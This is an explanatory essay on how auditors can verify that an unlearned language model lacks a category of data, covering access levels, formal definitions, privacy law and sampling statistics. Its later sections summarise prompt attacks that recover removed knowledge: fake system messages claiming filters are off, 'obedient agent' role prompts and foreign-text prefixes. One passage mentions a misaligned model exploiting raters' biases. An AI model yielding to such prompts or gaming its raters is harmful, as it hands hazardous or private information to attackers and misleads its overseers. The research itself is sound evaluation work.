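# Verifying that a trained model is free of a category of data: what an audit must examine and what it can prove

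## How a trained model holds what it learned, and how an auditor can examine it

Machine unlearning removes chosen data or knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it to remove personal records that someone wants deleted, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help an attacker. They eventually have to convince someone else that it worked. Suppose a developer announces that its language model has lost its hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, such as how to find an unpatched flaw in a server and build a working attack on it. A regulator asks an auditor to confirm this.

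The obvious first step is to test the model with questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, because the team filtered out sensitive information before release. The paper also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that lowers a model's score on these questions while largely preserving its general ability in fields such as biology and computer science. If the developer's model scores no better than guessing, that is evidence about how it answers these questions, but the developer's claim is about the model itself.

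### How documents become parameters

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them. A large model has billions of weights, and once training has fixed them, they determine what the model computes from a given input.

Training starts from random numbers. The model processes a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.) A quantity called the loss measures how badly it did: for each word it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. The training program then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in that direction:

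θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the average loss over the batch, ∇L is the list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each parameter, and η is a small step size. Real training adds refinements to this rule and repeats it many times.

During training, an article about breaking into web servers affects a huge number of parameters at once, and the training program averages its effect with those of the other documents in the batch before changing any parameter. Developers do not normally record how much each document changed each parameter. Even a perfect record would not let them remove the article's effect, because each training step starts from the parameter values that earlier steps produced.

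Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the number contained in one document. Document A contains 4 and document B contains 10, so training on A moves the parameter to 2, and then training on B moves it to 6. Subtracting A's step of 2 from the final value leaves 4, but a model trained on B alone would have ended at 5. The final value also isn't enough to identify A and B as the training documents, since one document containing 12 would have produced it too.

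A database, by contrast, stores each customer's record in its own row with its own address, so an administrator who deletes it can show an inspector that it is gone. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that deleting personal information from a database is not enough once a model has trained on it, because the model may have memorised the information and somebody may be able to reconstruct it. They add that the law treats deletion as something that either happened or did not, while the available checks on models give only probabilistic guarantees.

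A model does not necessarily spread every fact evenly over all its parameters. Barez and colleagues list methods that search for the parts most strongly associated with a piece of knowledge, then edit or remove them. But researchers have to find these associations by experiment after training.

The parts in question have names. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which reads a running list of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back. Inside a layer are neurons. A typical neuron computes

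a = f(w · x + b)

and adds a · v to the running list. The list it reads is x. The values w, b and v are parameters, and f is a simple fixed function that gives values at or near zero for many inputs. So the neuron always adds the same pattern, v, and the input settles only how much of it. The values a and x are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The parameters stay the same whether the question is about soup or about firewalls, while the activations change. This is awkward for an auditor, because a neuron that matters only for attack code may stay near zero through thousands of harmless prompts.

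### What to compare the model with

To remove knowledge from a model, a developer needs a set of examples of it, called the forget set. Here, that might be several thousand write-ups of attacks. Barez and colleagues define the goal in terms of such a set. The changed system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge or behaviour that the examples demonstrate, and it should perform no worse on unrelated tasks. An exam directly tests only what the model exhibits, so a model could pass it and still retain the knowledge.

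The regulator asked about all hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and the several thousand write-ups in the forget set are only a sample of it. That knowledge also has no clear boundary, because the same report can help one person repair a flaw and another exploit it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. "Lost" can also mean several things, from "never trained on" to "no longer produces when asked".

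Whichever meaning the developer intends, the natural standard is a reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the category. This is better than expecting a score of zero, because on four-option questions a model without the relevant knowledge still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time, and more often where general computing knowledge rules out an option or two. If the original model scores 60% and a reference model scores 31%, an unlearned model that also scores 31% at least behaves like one that never had the material. A score of 12% ought to worry the auditor, since a model can hardly do so much worse than chance unless something in it still distinguishes the right answers. Ideally the auditor would have several reference models, because two training runs on the same data can produce different parameters and somewhat different scores.

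For a large model, the auditor will usually have no reference model trained without the data. Producing one means repeating the whole training run without that data, which Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, call infeasible for large language models. The practical alternative is to adjust the existing parameters, which they note comes without formal guarantees. A developer that could train a good reference model could also release it instead of the unlearned model. To train one that excludes a whole category of data, someone would first have to find every document in that category.

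Researchers get around the problem by using invented data. TOFU, one benchmark that Goel and colleagues use, consists of 200 profiles of fictitious authors, so it is easy to obtain a model that was not trained on them. This is harder for hazardous cybersecurity, because the web text on which developers train contains so much material about attacks. Goel and colleagues also compare models before and after unlearning, and report that information about the forgotten data often survives inside models whose outputs appear free of it. This comparison can show how much a model changed, but not what a model trained without the data would have looked like.

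### What the auditor gets to see

How much of this an auditor can investigate depends on the access the developer grants. The usual vocabulary for describing this access comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When they wrote it, outside audits of leading models, as far as the public knew, involved little more than sending questions and reading answers. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

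**Black-box access** lets the auditor only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to ask the WMDP questions and to try to elicit an answer by rephrasing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for any audit, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works with any internal design. But it is a weak basis for a claim of absence. Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and that the auditor cannot study the filters around a model separately from the model itself. If the system refuses a request for attack code, for example, the knowledge may be gone, or a filter may have caught the request before the model processed it. Some developers can help by switching the filters off or by supplying a version of the model without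 the training that makes it refuse.

An auditor with access to output probabilities can see how likely each possible answer was, as well as the answer the model gave. A model may decline to answer a multiple-choice question and still give the correct letter far more probability than the wrong ones. A single query can reveal this, while sampling answers might take thousands of queries. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data, mostly relies on such probabilities. A developer might hesitate to share them because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

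With white-box access, an auditor can read and change the model's weights and see its activations. The auditor can then test the claim directly in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to find out whether they still carry information about cyberattacks. The other is a relearning test, in which the auditor trains the model briefly on a little cybersecurity text and checks whether it also recovers knowledge that the text doesn't contain. The developer can allow both tests without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that runs the auditor's tests on the developer's machines without letting anyone copy the weights. They also describe secure on-site rooms for auditors.

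**Training data, code and logs.** Casper and colleagues call access to these materials outside-the-box access, and they don't count it as part of even complete access to the weights. These materials are the only direct evidence that a model never learned from the category, rather than learning from it and later losing what it learned. Charnock and colleagues grade what a developer might disclose. The lowest level is a list of excluded topics and websites. The middle level is an estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filters. The highest level is a detailed breakdown of the dataset, the rules for including and excluding text, and the right to run controlled searches. The middle level is already very useful for checking the cybersecurity claim. If an auditor learns that a filter missed 2% of the relevant documents, for example, they know that the model trained on some.

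Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count further training of the model as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put training on the auditor's own data in an intermediate "grey-box" class. An audit report would therefore be more useful if it listed the operations the auditor could run than if it only described the access as "grey-box".

### What developers grant in practice

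In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had black-box access, limited information that they frequently could not verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information usually do so under custom contracts, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the first at best, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, which matters to an auditor who relies on training logs because the developer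 wrote them.

At least one evaluator has since gained wider access. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, ran a pilot review of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Press accounts of the limits differ. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from what METR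 publishes. The difference is large for an audit of the weights, because an auditor would struggle to interpret them without the architecture. NDTV does not report whether the team can examine weights or activations.

An auditor may also be allowed to see evidence but not to publish it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Then, in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That review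 was about the pace of research. An audit meant to prove that a model lacked a category of data would need training information, which Anthropic names among the commercially sensitive things it cannot share with the public. The regulator in the example might well receive the auditor's verdict with very little of the reasoning behind it.

### Two meanings of "the full parameter space"

A regulator dissatisfied with sampled answers may demand that the audit cover "the full parameter space". This phrase has two possible meanings, which require very different amounts of work.

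Examining a trained model may mean reading every one of its parameters. A model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each fills two gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can read in seconds, but it is hard to work out what the parameters compute together.

Parameter space is the set of all settings that a model's parameters could take. The model under audit is a single point in that space, and every other point is a different model of the same design. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, a number about 4.8 billion digits long. That is too many to check one by one, and the regulator should not want them checked. If a design is capable of learning to attack servers, some of its possible settings produce models that can do so. Every such design would therefore fail a requirement that no setting contain the knowledge, even if the developer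 had never trained the model on hacking material.

Parameter values close to the model's own still matter to an audit. A relearning test changes the parameters slightly through further training and examines the resulting model. If a few training steps restore the ability to attack servers, the regulator will want to know, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then do the same training.

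## What it means for a model to be free of a category of data

Before an auditor can choose tests, the developer in the example has to explain what it means by "lost". At least four claims could stand behind the word:

1. Provenance: the developer never trained the model on material from the category.
2. Influence: the developer's procedure produces models with the same probabilities, or nearly the same, as training without the material would.
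3. Knowledge: nobody can recover the information from the model.
4. Behaviour: the model does not act on the information, whether by stating it or by using it in some other task.

The provenance claim implies the influence claim, because removing material that was never in the training set changes nothing. None of the other eleven inferences from one claim to another holds in general. Suppose a health service trains a model on patient records, including ten thousand from one clinic. Those records may shift the model's estimate of normal blood pressure without any single record being recoverable. The knowledge claim is then true of the clinic's patients, but the provenance and influence claims are false, because the health service used their records and the records changed the model.

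*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the confusion about unlearning to people switching between different senses in which a model can be free of data. The paper separates removal, which takes away the effect of chosen training data on the parameters, from suppression, which makes unwanted content less likely in the outputs. Unlearning originally meant removal. From around 2016, researchers and policymakers presented it as a way to honour the European right to erasure without destroying a whole model for each request. With generative models, the word came to include suppression, and most unlearning methods for these models now suppress. The paper says suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and compares them to the techniques developers use to steer a model's behaviour.

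### The influence claim in symbols

Two training runs on the same data differ by chance, and the resulting models may give significantly different outputs for the same prompt, as Bogen and colleagues note. The influence claim therefore has to compare probabilities rather than require unlearning to give exactly the weights that retraining would have given.

Let R be the model that results from training from scratch without the forget set. Let U be the model that results from training on everything and then unlearning the forget set. Both are random. The unlearning procedure meets the standard for given numbers ε and δ if, for every set S of models,

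P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ

and

P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ S) + δ

P(U ∈ S) is the probability that unlearning yields a model in S. S can be any set of models, such as all those that score above 40% on the WMDP questions or all those that complete a certain phone number correctly. Any test an auditor might run on a finished model divides models into those that pass and those that fail. So the inequalities offer far more than an exam can, because they limit what every possible test could find, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

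ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If 1% of retrained models would complete the phone number, then with ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a million, at most about 1.11% of unlearned models will. With ε = 5 the limit is 148%, so it has no effect. δ allows the procedure to fail completely some of the time. A procedure that retrains without the data 99 times in 100, and otherwise returns the original model unchanged, meets the standard with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

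The second inequality rules out cases that the first allows. Suppose half of all retrained models would offer a wrong guess at the phone number, while unlearned models never guess. With ε = 0.7, e^ε is just over 2, so the first inequality permits this. The second forbids it unless δ is at least a half. The unlearned models' failure to guess would reveal that someone had removed data, as the suspicious 12% exam score did in the earlier example.

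Retraining from scratch meets the standard perfectly, with both numbers at zero. Researchers often call it the gold standard, a phrase that Bogen and colleagues put in quotation marks. Some methods that need less computation come with mathematical proofs that the resulting model is similar to a retrained one. However, practical implementations don't always satisfy the proofs' assumptions, and researchers developed nearly all of these methods for simpler systems, such as classifiers, rather than models that write text.

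The definition applies to the procedure that produces the weights, so a finished set of weights, which is one sample from that procedure, cannot satisfy or violate it alone. Suppose two procedures deliver the same file. One retrains the model from scratch without the forget set and happens to produce those weights, so it meets the standard with ε = 0. The other stores the file and returns it every time. It fails badly because, if S contains only that file, the probability of an output in S is 1 for this procedure and practically 0 for a fresh retraining run. An auditor who has only the file cannot tell which procedure produced it. To check the influence claim, the auditor needs to know how the developer made the file, and needs either a proof about that method or enough repeated runs to estimate ε.

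### Four hard cases

Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. If a developer deletes every text about such molecules, keeps the school chemistry and trains a model from scratch, the provenance and influence claims are true. But if the model is good at chemistry, it can correctly give the formula of a poison when asked, even though no training document contained that formula, so the knowledge and behaviour claims are false.

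The influence standard even rules out fixing this by removing the model's ability to derive the formula. If 90% of models retrained without the toxic texts can still derive it, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the second inequality requires that at least 81% of unlearned models can derive it too.

A developer who claims that a model lacks certain information has to say whether the claim is relative or absolute. A relative claim means that the model makes the information no easier to get than a reference model would. An absolute claim means that nobody can get the information from the model at all, wherever it came from. Privacy seems to need the relative claim. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may generate a particular phone number even though the developer removed every document containing it, because the model has learned from other numbers. A program that picks ten digits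 at random will also produce any given number one time in ten billion, and that reveals nothing about anyone. Suppose instead that a model, asked for a named person's number, gets it right one time in a thousand, while a reference model does no better than random digits. The first model is ten million times more likely to give the right number, which corresponds to about 23 of the 33 bits of information in a ten-digit number.

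For the poison, a regulator presumably wants the absolute version, since the danger is the same whether the formula came from a forbidden paper or from permitted textbooks. Even then, the model's weights determine only part of the danger. A formula is not enough to make the molecule, and Bogen and colleagues stress that the harm also depends on the user. Someone who already has a recipe may need only an explanation of one reaction.

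Suppose a developer deletes a novel from the training data at its author's request and retrains the model, but leaves in thousands of reviews that name the characters, give away the ending and quote favourite passages. The provenance claim is true if the category is the text of the novel, and false if it is everything that conveys what the novel contains. The influence claim is likewise true only if the forget set excludes the reviews. The definition of influence holds the rest of the training set fixed, so the reviews don't count as the novel's influence even though nobody would have written them without the book. The knowledge claim is clearly false for the plot, and probably for a few well-known sentences.

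The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, such as ones from Disney World. The model can still produce an image that resembles Mickey Mouse when given his name as a prompt.

Bogen and colleagues apply the point to lawsuits. They argue that a company accused of copying an artist's work can't clear itself by retraining its model without the work and showing that similar images still come out, because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. They add that the artist can't prove the work mattered just by showing that the two models differ, because two training runs on identical data can differ as well.

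A model that has learned everything about attacking servers but always refuses to discuss it fails on provenance, influence and knowledge. It passes on behaviour only if it never slips, and perhaps not even then, because a model can act on information without revealing it. For example, a model trained on a woman's medical file might decline every question about her health and still rate her a bad insurance risk because of what was in the file.

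Suppression can also require the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. To block pictures of Spiderman, an output filter has to recognise him, and the developer will probably have trained it on pictures of him. The filter may therefore still contain this knowledge after the developer has removed it from the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also run the model without any filter.

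Conversely, a model that lacks the knowledge can still act on it when a user supplies it, which researchers call "ununlearning". If a user pastes a report about a server flaw into the prompt, a model with good general programming skills may be able to write the attack, no matter how thoroughly the developer removed such reports from the training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a privacy version in which a developer retrains a model without one person's data. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers their state of health from patterns it learned about similar people.

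Text written by other models makes provenance hard to determine. Suppose company A trains a model on attack write-ups, and company B trains its own model only on text that A's model wrote. If that text explains attacks, B has trained on the category even though it never used an original write-up. If the text only answers everyday programming questions, B can truthfully say that it contains nothing about attacks. Some knowledge of attacks might still pass to B's model, but testing this requires experiments, since B's training data would not show it.

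Whether the influence claim holds in this case depends on how far back the imagined retraining starts. If B retrains on the same text, there is nothing to remove, so the claim holds trivially. The result might be different if A first retrained its model without the write-ups and generated new text for B. An auditor of B would need A's records to find out, and A has no obvious reason to supply them.

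### Why a category is harder than a list

When the developer has a list of documents, a model "without the data" is one trained again after those documents are deleted. For a category, someone must first decide which documents belong on the list. The formal definition does not settle this, since each way of drawing the boundary produces a different forget set and a different reference model. In a training set of a billion documents, two reviewers who disagree about one document in a thousand disagree about a million documents. The same procedure might meet the influence standard on a narrow reading of "hazardous cybersecurity" and fail it on a broad one.

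Suppose the category is text about consciousness. An essay on what it is like to be in pain clearly belongs. A manual for anaesthetists probably does too, since much of it is about making patients unconscious and checking that they stay so. A meditation guide, a first-person novel and the sentence "she woke up cold" are harder to classify. A rule broad enough to catch all of these would delete most fiction, while a narrow rule would leave plenty of material from which a model could learn the concept.

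Even for one person, it can be unclear which data counts as theirs. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should delete when someone wants their pictures taken out of a training set. The request could cover only photographs of that person alone, or family photographs as well, or every photograph with the person in the background. Deletion laws tend to avoid the question by tying the right to something concrete, such as a user account, but developers do not usually organise training examples by the person they concern. Similarly, deleting the copyrighted images of Spiderman leaves images of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also delete a great deal that nobody wanted removed.

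A list of documents can also miss paraphrases of the material it covers. If a developer deletes a write-up of an attack, a translation, a lecture transcript or a forum post summarising the method may remain. Barez and colleagues therefore include, among their criteria for judging unlearning, whether the effect extends to other ways of expressing the material in the forget set. A filter that searches by meaning will find more of these versions than one that matches exact words, but it also makes errors.

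Documents that are harmless on their own can also be hazardous in combination, which a yes-or-no label on each document cannot capture. Suppose one document explains how a common server handles logins, another describes its error messages, and a third teaches general methods for finding programming mistakes. Each is ordinary teaching material, but together they may be enough for a capable model to work out an attack. The developer must either delete material that defenders need or leave all three documents in place.

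A model that loses one method may still reach the same result by another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that loses a particular chemical synthesis but can still arrive at a harmful substance from different starting materials. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it involves removing specific, identifiable data rather than controlling a broad capability.

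They also discuss a very different use: removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as who made it and how its developers train it. A model whose goals differ from its developers' could exploit such facts, for instance by playing to the known biases of the people who rate its answers. But these facts appear throughout textbooks, news reports and research papers about AI, and users want models to answer questions about those too.

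### Where the law sets the threshold

Privacy regulators have had to decide when a model still contains somebody's personal data, and their answers come closest to the knowledge claim, with a limit on the effort involved. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The Board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never designed the model to produce it. Regulators must therefore judge case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

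A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person concerned. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect more testing of a published model than of one that only a company's employees can access.

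The EDPB attaches no number to "insignificant", so a developer cannot directly translate the threshold into an ε and a δ. It does say that an assessment should consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures applied to outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting extraction by someone who has the model. A developer that relies on refusals or filters has therefore not shown that its model is anonymous. Successful tests against well-known attacks are evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The burden of proof falls on the developer, because a regulator that cannot confirm from the documentation and the rest of its assessment that the developer took effective measures may conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability.

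Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then anonymizes the model. If the developer can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR would not apply to that operation and that the unlawful training should not affect it. The Board also says that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, and lists it among the attacks that regulators could expect to see tested. Being able to tell that a person's record was in the training set can therefore count against anonymity, even if nobody can reconstruct the record.

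How South Korea's rule on destroying personal information applies to models is an open question. The statute, quoted in a 2026 ZDNet Korea column by the AI team of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, requires an organisation that destroys personal information to make sure nobody can restore or reproduce it. Under the privacy commission's guideline, this means making recovery impossible with current technology at a cost that society would consider reasonable. For a database, the organisation deletes the entry, clears the backups and destroys the storage media.

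The column offers two readings of the rule for a model. The rule might concern only whether someone can reproduce the original data, or it might also require removing any influence that remains in the model's statistical structure. According to the column, the second reading would be hard to satisfy with current technology, while the first leaves open how to treat what the model has learned. This choice resembles the one between the knowledge claim and the influence claim. Because of the cost limit, the same file could also meet the test one year and fail it later, once recovery becomes cheaper.

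In October 2026, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on ten large model developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The report seems to have settled little about erasure. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO expects developers to have effective mechanisms for people's rights, including erasure, and does not accept technical complexity as an excuse for breaking the law. However, TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the provisions on which the ICO focused its supervision, and these include the rights of access and objection but not the right to erasure.

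TLT adds that the ICO is monitoring machine unlearning to understand how mature the methods are. Neither law firm reports a test for when a developer has erased someone from a model. They do report that the ICO judges case by case whether a model may contain personal data, based on whether someone could use it to single out a person, link records about the same person or extract data. In its own announcement, the ICO acknowledged that current training practices make it technically challenging to comply with the law, and said it was raising this difficulty with the government.

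The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* summarises responses from developers, who mainly argued that retraining a model to erase the influence of personal data would be impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted to handle erasure in the application, particularly with output filters, which would support a claim about the system's behaviour rather than about the data's influence on the model.

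There is some precedent for accepting suppression of information in place of deletion. As Bogen and colleagues recount, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google should hide certain results from searchers in the relevant countries, without necessarily requiring it to delete the information from its underlying storage. But Google keeps its index on its own machines, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the stored information as well as the means to query it.

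These rules mostly concern identified people. European law also protects whole categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The EDPB put out draft guidelines on collecting training data from the web, with consultation open until 30 October 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) summarises them as saying that developers should filter for data in these categories before and after collection, delete what they identify, and test models to reduce the risk that it appears in outputs. A developer could do all of this and still be unable to make any of the four claims without qualification. The ICO found that developers are likely to be processing data in these categories, intentionally or not, unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none.

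For hazardous knowledge, Bogen and colleagues quote a threshold from a since-rescinded US executive order, which covered models that pose a serious risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One natural reading compares what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine. A model could then contain a good deal of hazardous text and stay under the threshold if that text is easy to find elsewhere. A model trained on no such text could still exceed the threshold by explaining chemistry well.

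## What sampled outputs can show

Of the four claims a developer might make about a model, the behaviour claim is the only one an auditor can test just by using the model. The auditor in the example might send 10,000 prompts about attacking servers and find nothing hazardous in the answers. A short calculation shows how much that result proves.

### What a clean sample proves

Let p be the probability that the model gives a hazardous answer to a prompt drawn from some fixed source, such as last month's user queries. If the auditor draws n prompts independently from that source, the probability that every answer is clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

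(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 prompts produce no hazardous answers, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a model that answers a million such queries a day, that still allows up to about 300 hazardous answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the auditor would need three million prompts with no hazardous answers. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the auditor can't establish that from the sample.

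The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 100 questions and words each in 100 ways. If the model fails on either all versions of a question or none, the 10,000 prompts provide no more evidence than 100 would, and the limit rises to 3%. The rule also covers only failures that somebody notices. Auditors often use a second model to grade the answers, and if it misses half of the hazardous ones, the limit doubles.

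A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample. Suppose one user query in 100,000 begins with a certain odd phrase, and the model always gives a hazardous answer to those queries. A sample of 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. At a million queries a day, ordinary users would trigger about ten failures, well within the limit, but an attacker who learned the phrase could trigger one with every query.

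The auditor can't close this gap by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible prompts of 50 tokens. A machine trying a billion a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26 of them. With so many possible prompts, a sample can't prove that none produces an attack. Even if 10^240 of them did, they would be only one in ten billion. The 3/n rule still holds because it doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts, just as a pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

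### How scores move when the questions change

Experiments on unlearned models show how much the choice of prompts can matter. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them, about whom TOFU has 40 questions. The team, which included Microsoft staff, presented the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), published on Microsoft Research's blog in November.

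The standard measure is Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the 40 questions with that of a reference model that never trained on the two authors. A score near 1 means a close match. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model rewrite the questions in eight styles and try again when an attempt failed. Some prompts were framed as academic requests, for example, and others included a fake system message saying that content filters were off. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

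| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success, average | Least effective style | Most effective style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against what the paper calls the unprotected base model, which had apparently learned about all 200 authors and unlearned nothing. So by one measure the SimNPO model almost perfectly matched a model that had never encountered the two authors, but by the other it was not much better protected than the base model.

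The attack figures probably overstate what the models had kept. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with the judge's verdict on three. In one of these, the model's output said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored it 0.739. Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a successful attack is a model revealing that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model not trained on any information about him might well infer from his surname. Retrying failed attacks also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Gupta and colleagues report no attack score for a reference model, so it is unclear how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% comes from guessing.

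Guesswork can't explain every output, though. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style. The AltPO model generated the correct answer that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize.

It is also unclear how much the clever prompting contributed. The plainest style of attack did little more than tell the model to answer fully from its training data, and it worked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Much of the gap may therefore come from the measures, since Forget Quality compares statistics of two models' behaviour and doesn't count correct answers.

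In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much less recovery on the same benchmark. They scored answers by how much of the correct answer's wording they contained, in the right order. A model trained on TOFU scored 0.732 on questions about ten authors before unlearning them with SimNPO and 0.267 afterward. The team's best audit method raised the score only to 0.295.

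Their results for real celebrities were very different. They trained a model to refuse questions about 30 famous people, and it then scored 0.456 on a test covering ten of them. When they told the model to play an absolutely obedient agent, the score rose to 0.805, close to its 0.794 before unlearning. The team suggests that unlearning worked better on TOFU because the procedure used the exact material the model had learned from. Removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge is closer to the celebrity case, because the model picked up that knowledge from all over the web.

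### One method that failed and several that held

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), Jang, Hossain and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They examined the models' answers, their probabilities for the four options, and probes trained on their activations. They also changed the prompts, for instance by turning questions into poems, removing technical terms, or adding irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before the questions.

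The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with either RMU or a method called ELM, it scored about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The ELM model gave a valid letter 90% of the time, usually the wrong one, while the RMU model gave a valid letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those letters were right. Jang and colleagues scored every invalid answer as a guess, which gives the RMU model 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

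Multiple-choice scores are ambiguous. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that a wrong choice may mean the knowledge is gone, the model now ranks the options differently, or it can no longer write coherent text. An auditor should therefore include some questions that require written answers.

When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text in front of the questions, the ELM model's score rose to 57.3%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing puts the ELM model at 78% of the original model's performance. With the Hindi text in place, the probes could also recover the answers from the model's activations. An auditor who had tried only English prompts might well have passed this model.

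No other method showed a comparable recovery. RMU, PB&J and RR withstood all the prompts, and their models kept most of their general ability. The remaining four methods also withstood the prompts, but their models did worse on general questions, so some of their apparent robustness may come from general damage to the models.

The option probabilities added little in this comparison because they mostly agreed with the letters the models gave. They can reveal more in other cases. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic researchers found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most of the cybersecurity questions they could once answer.

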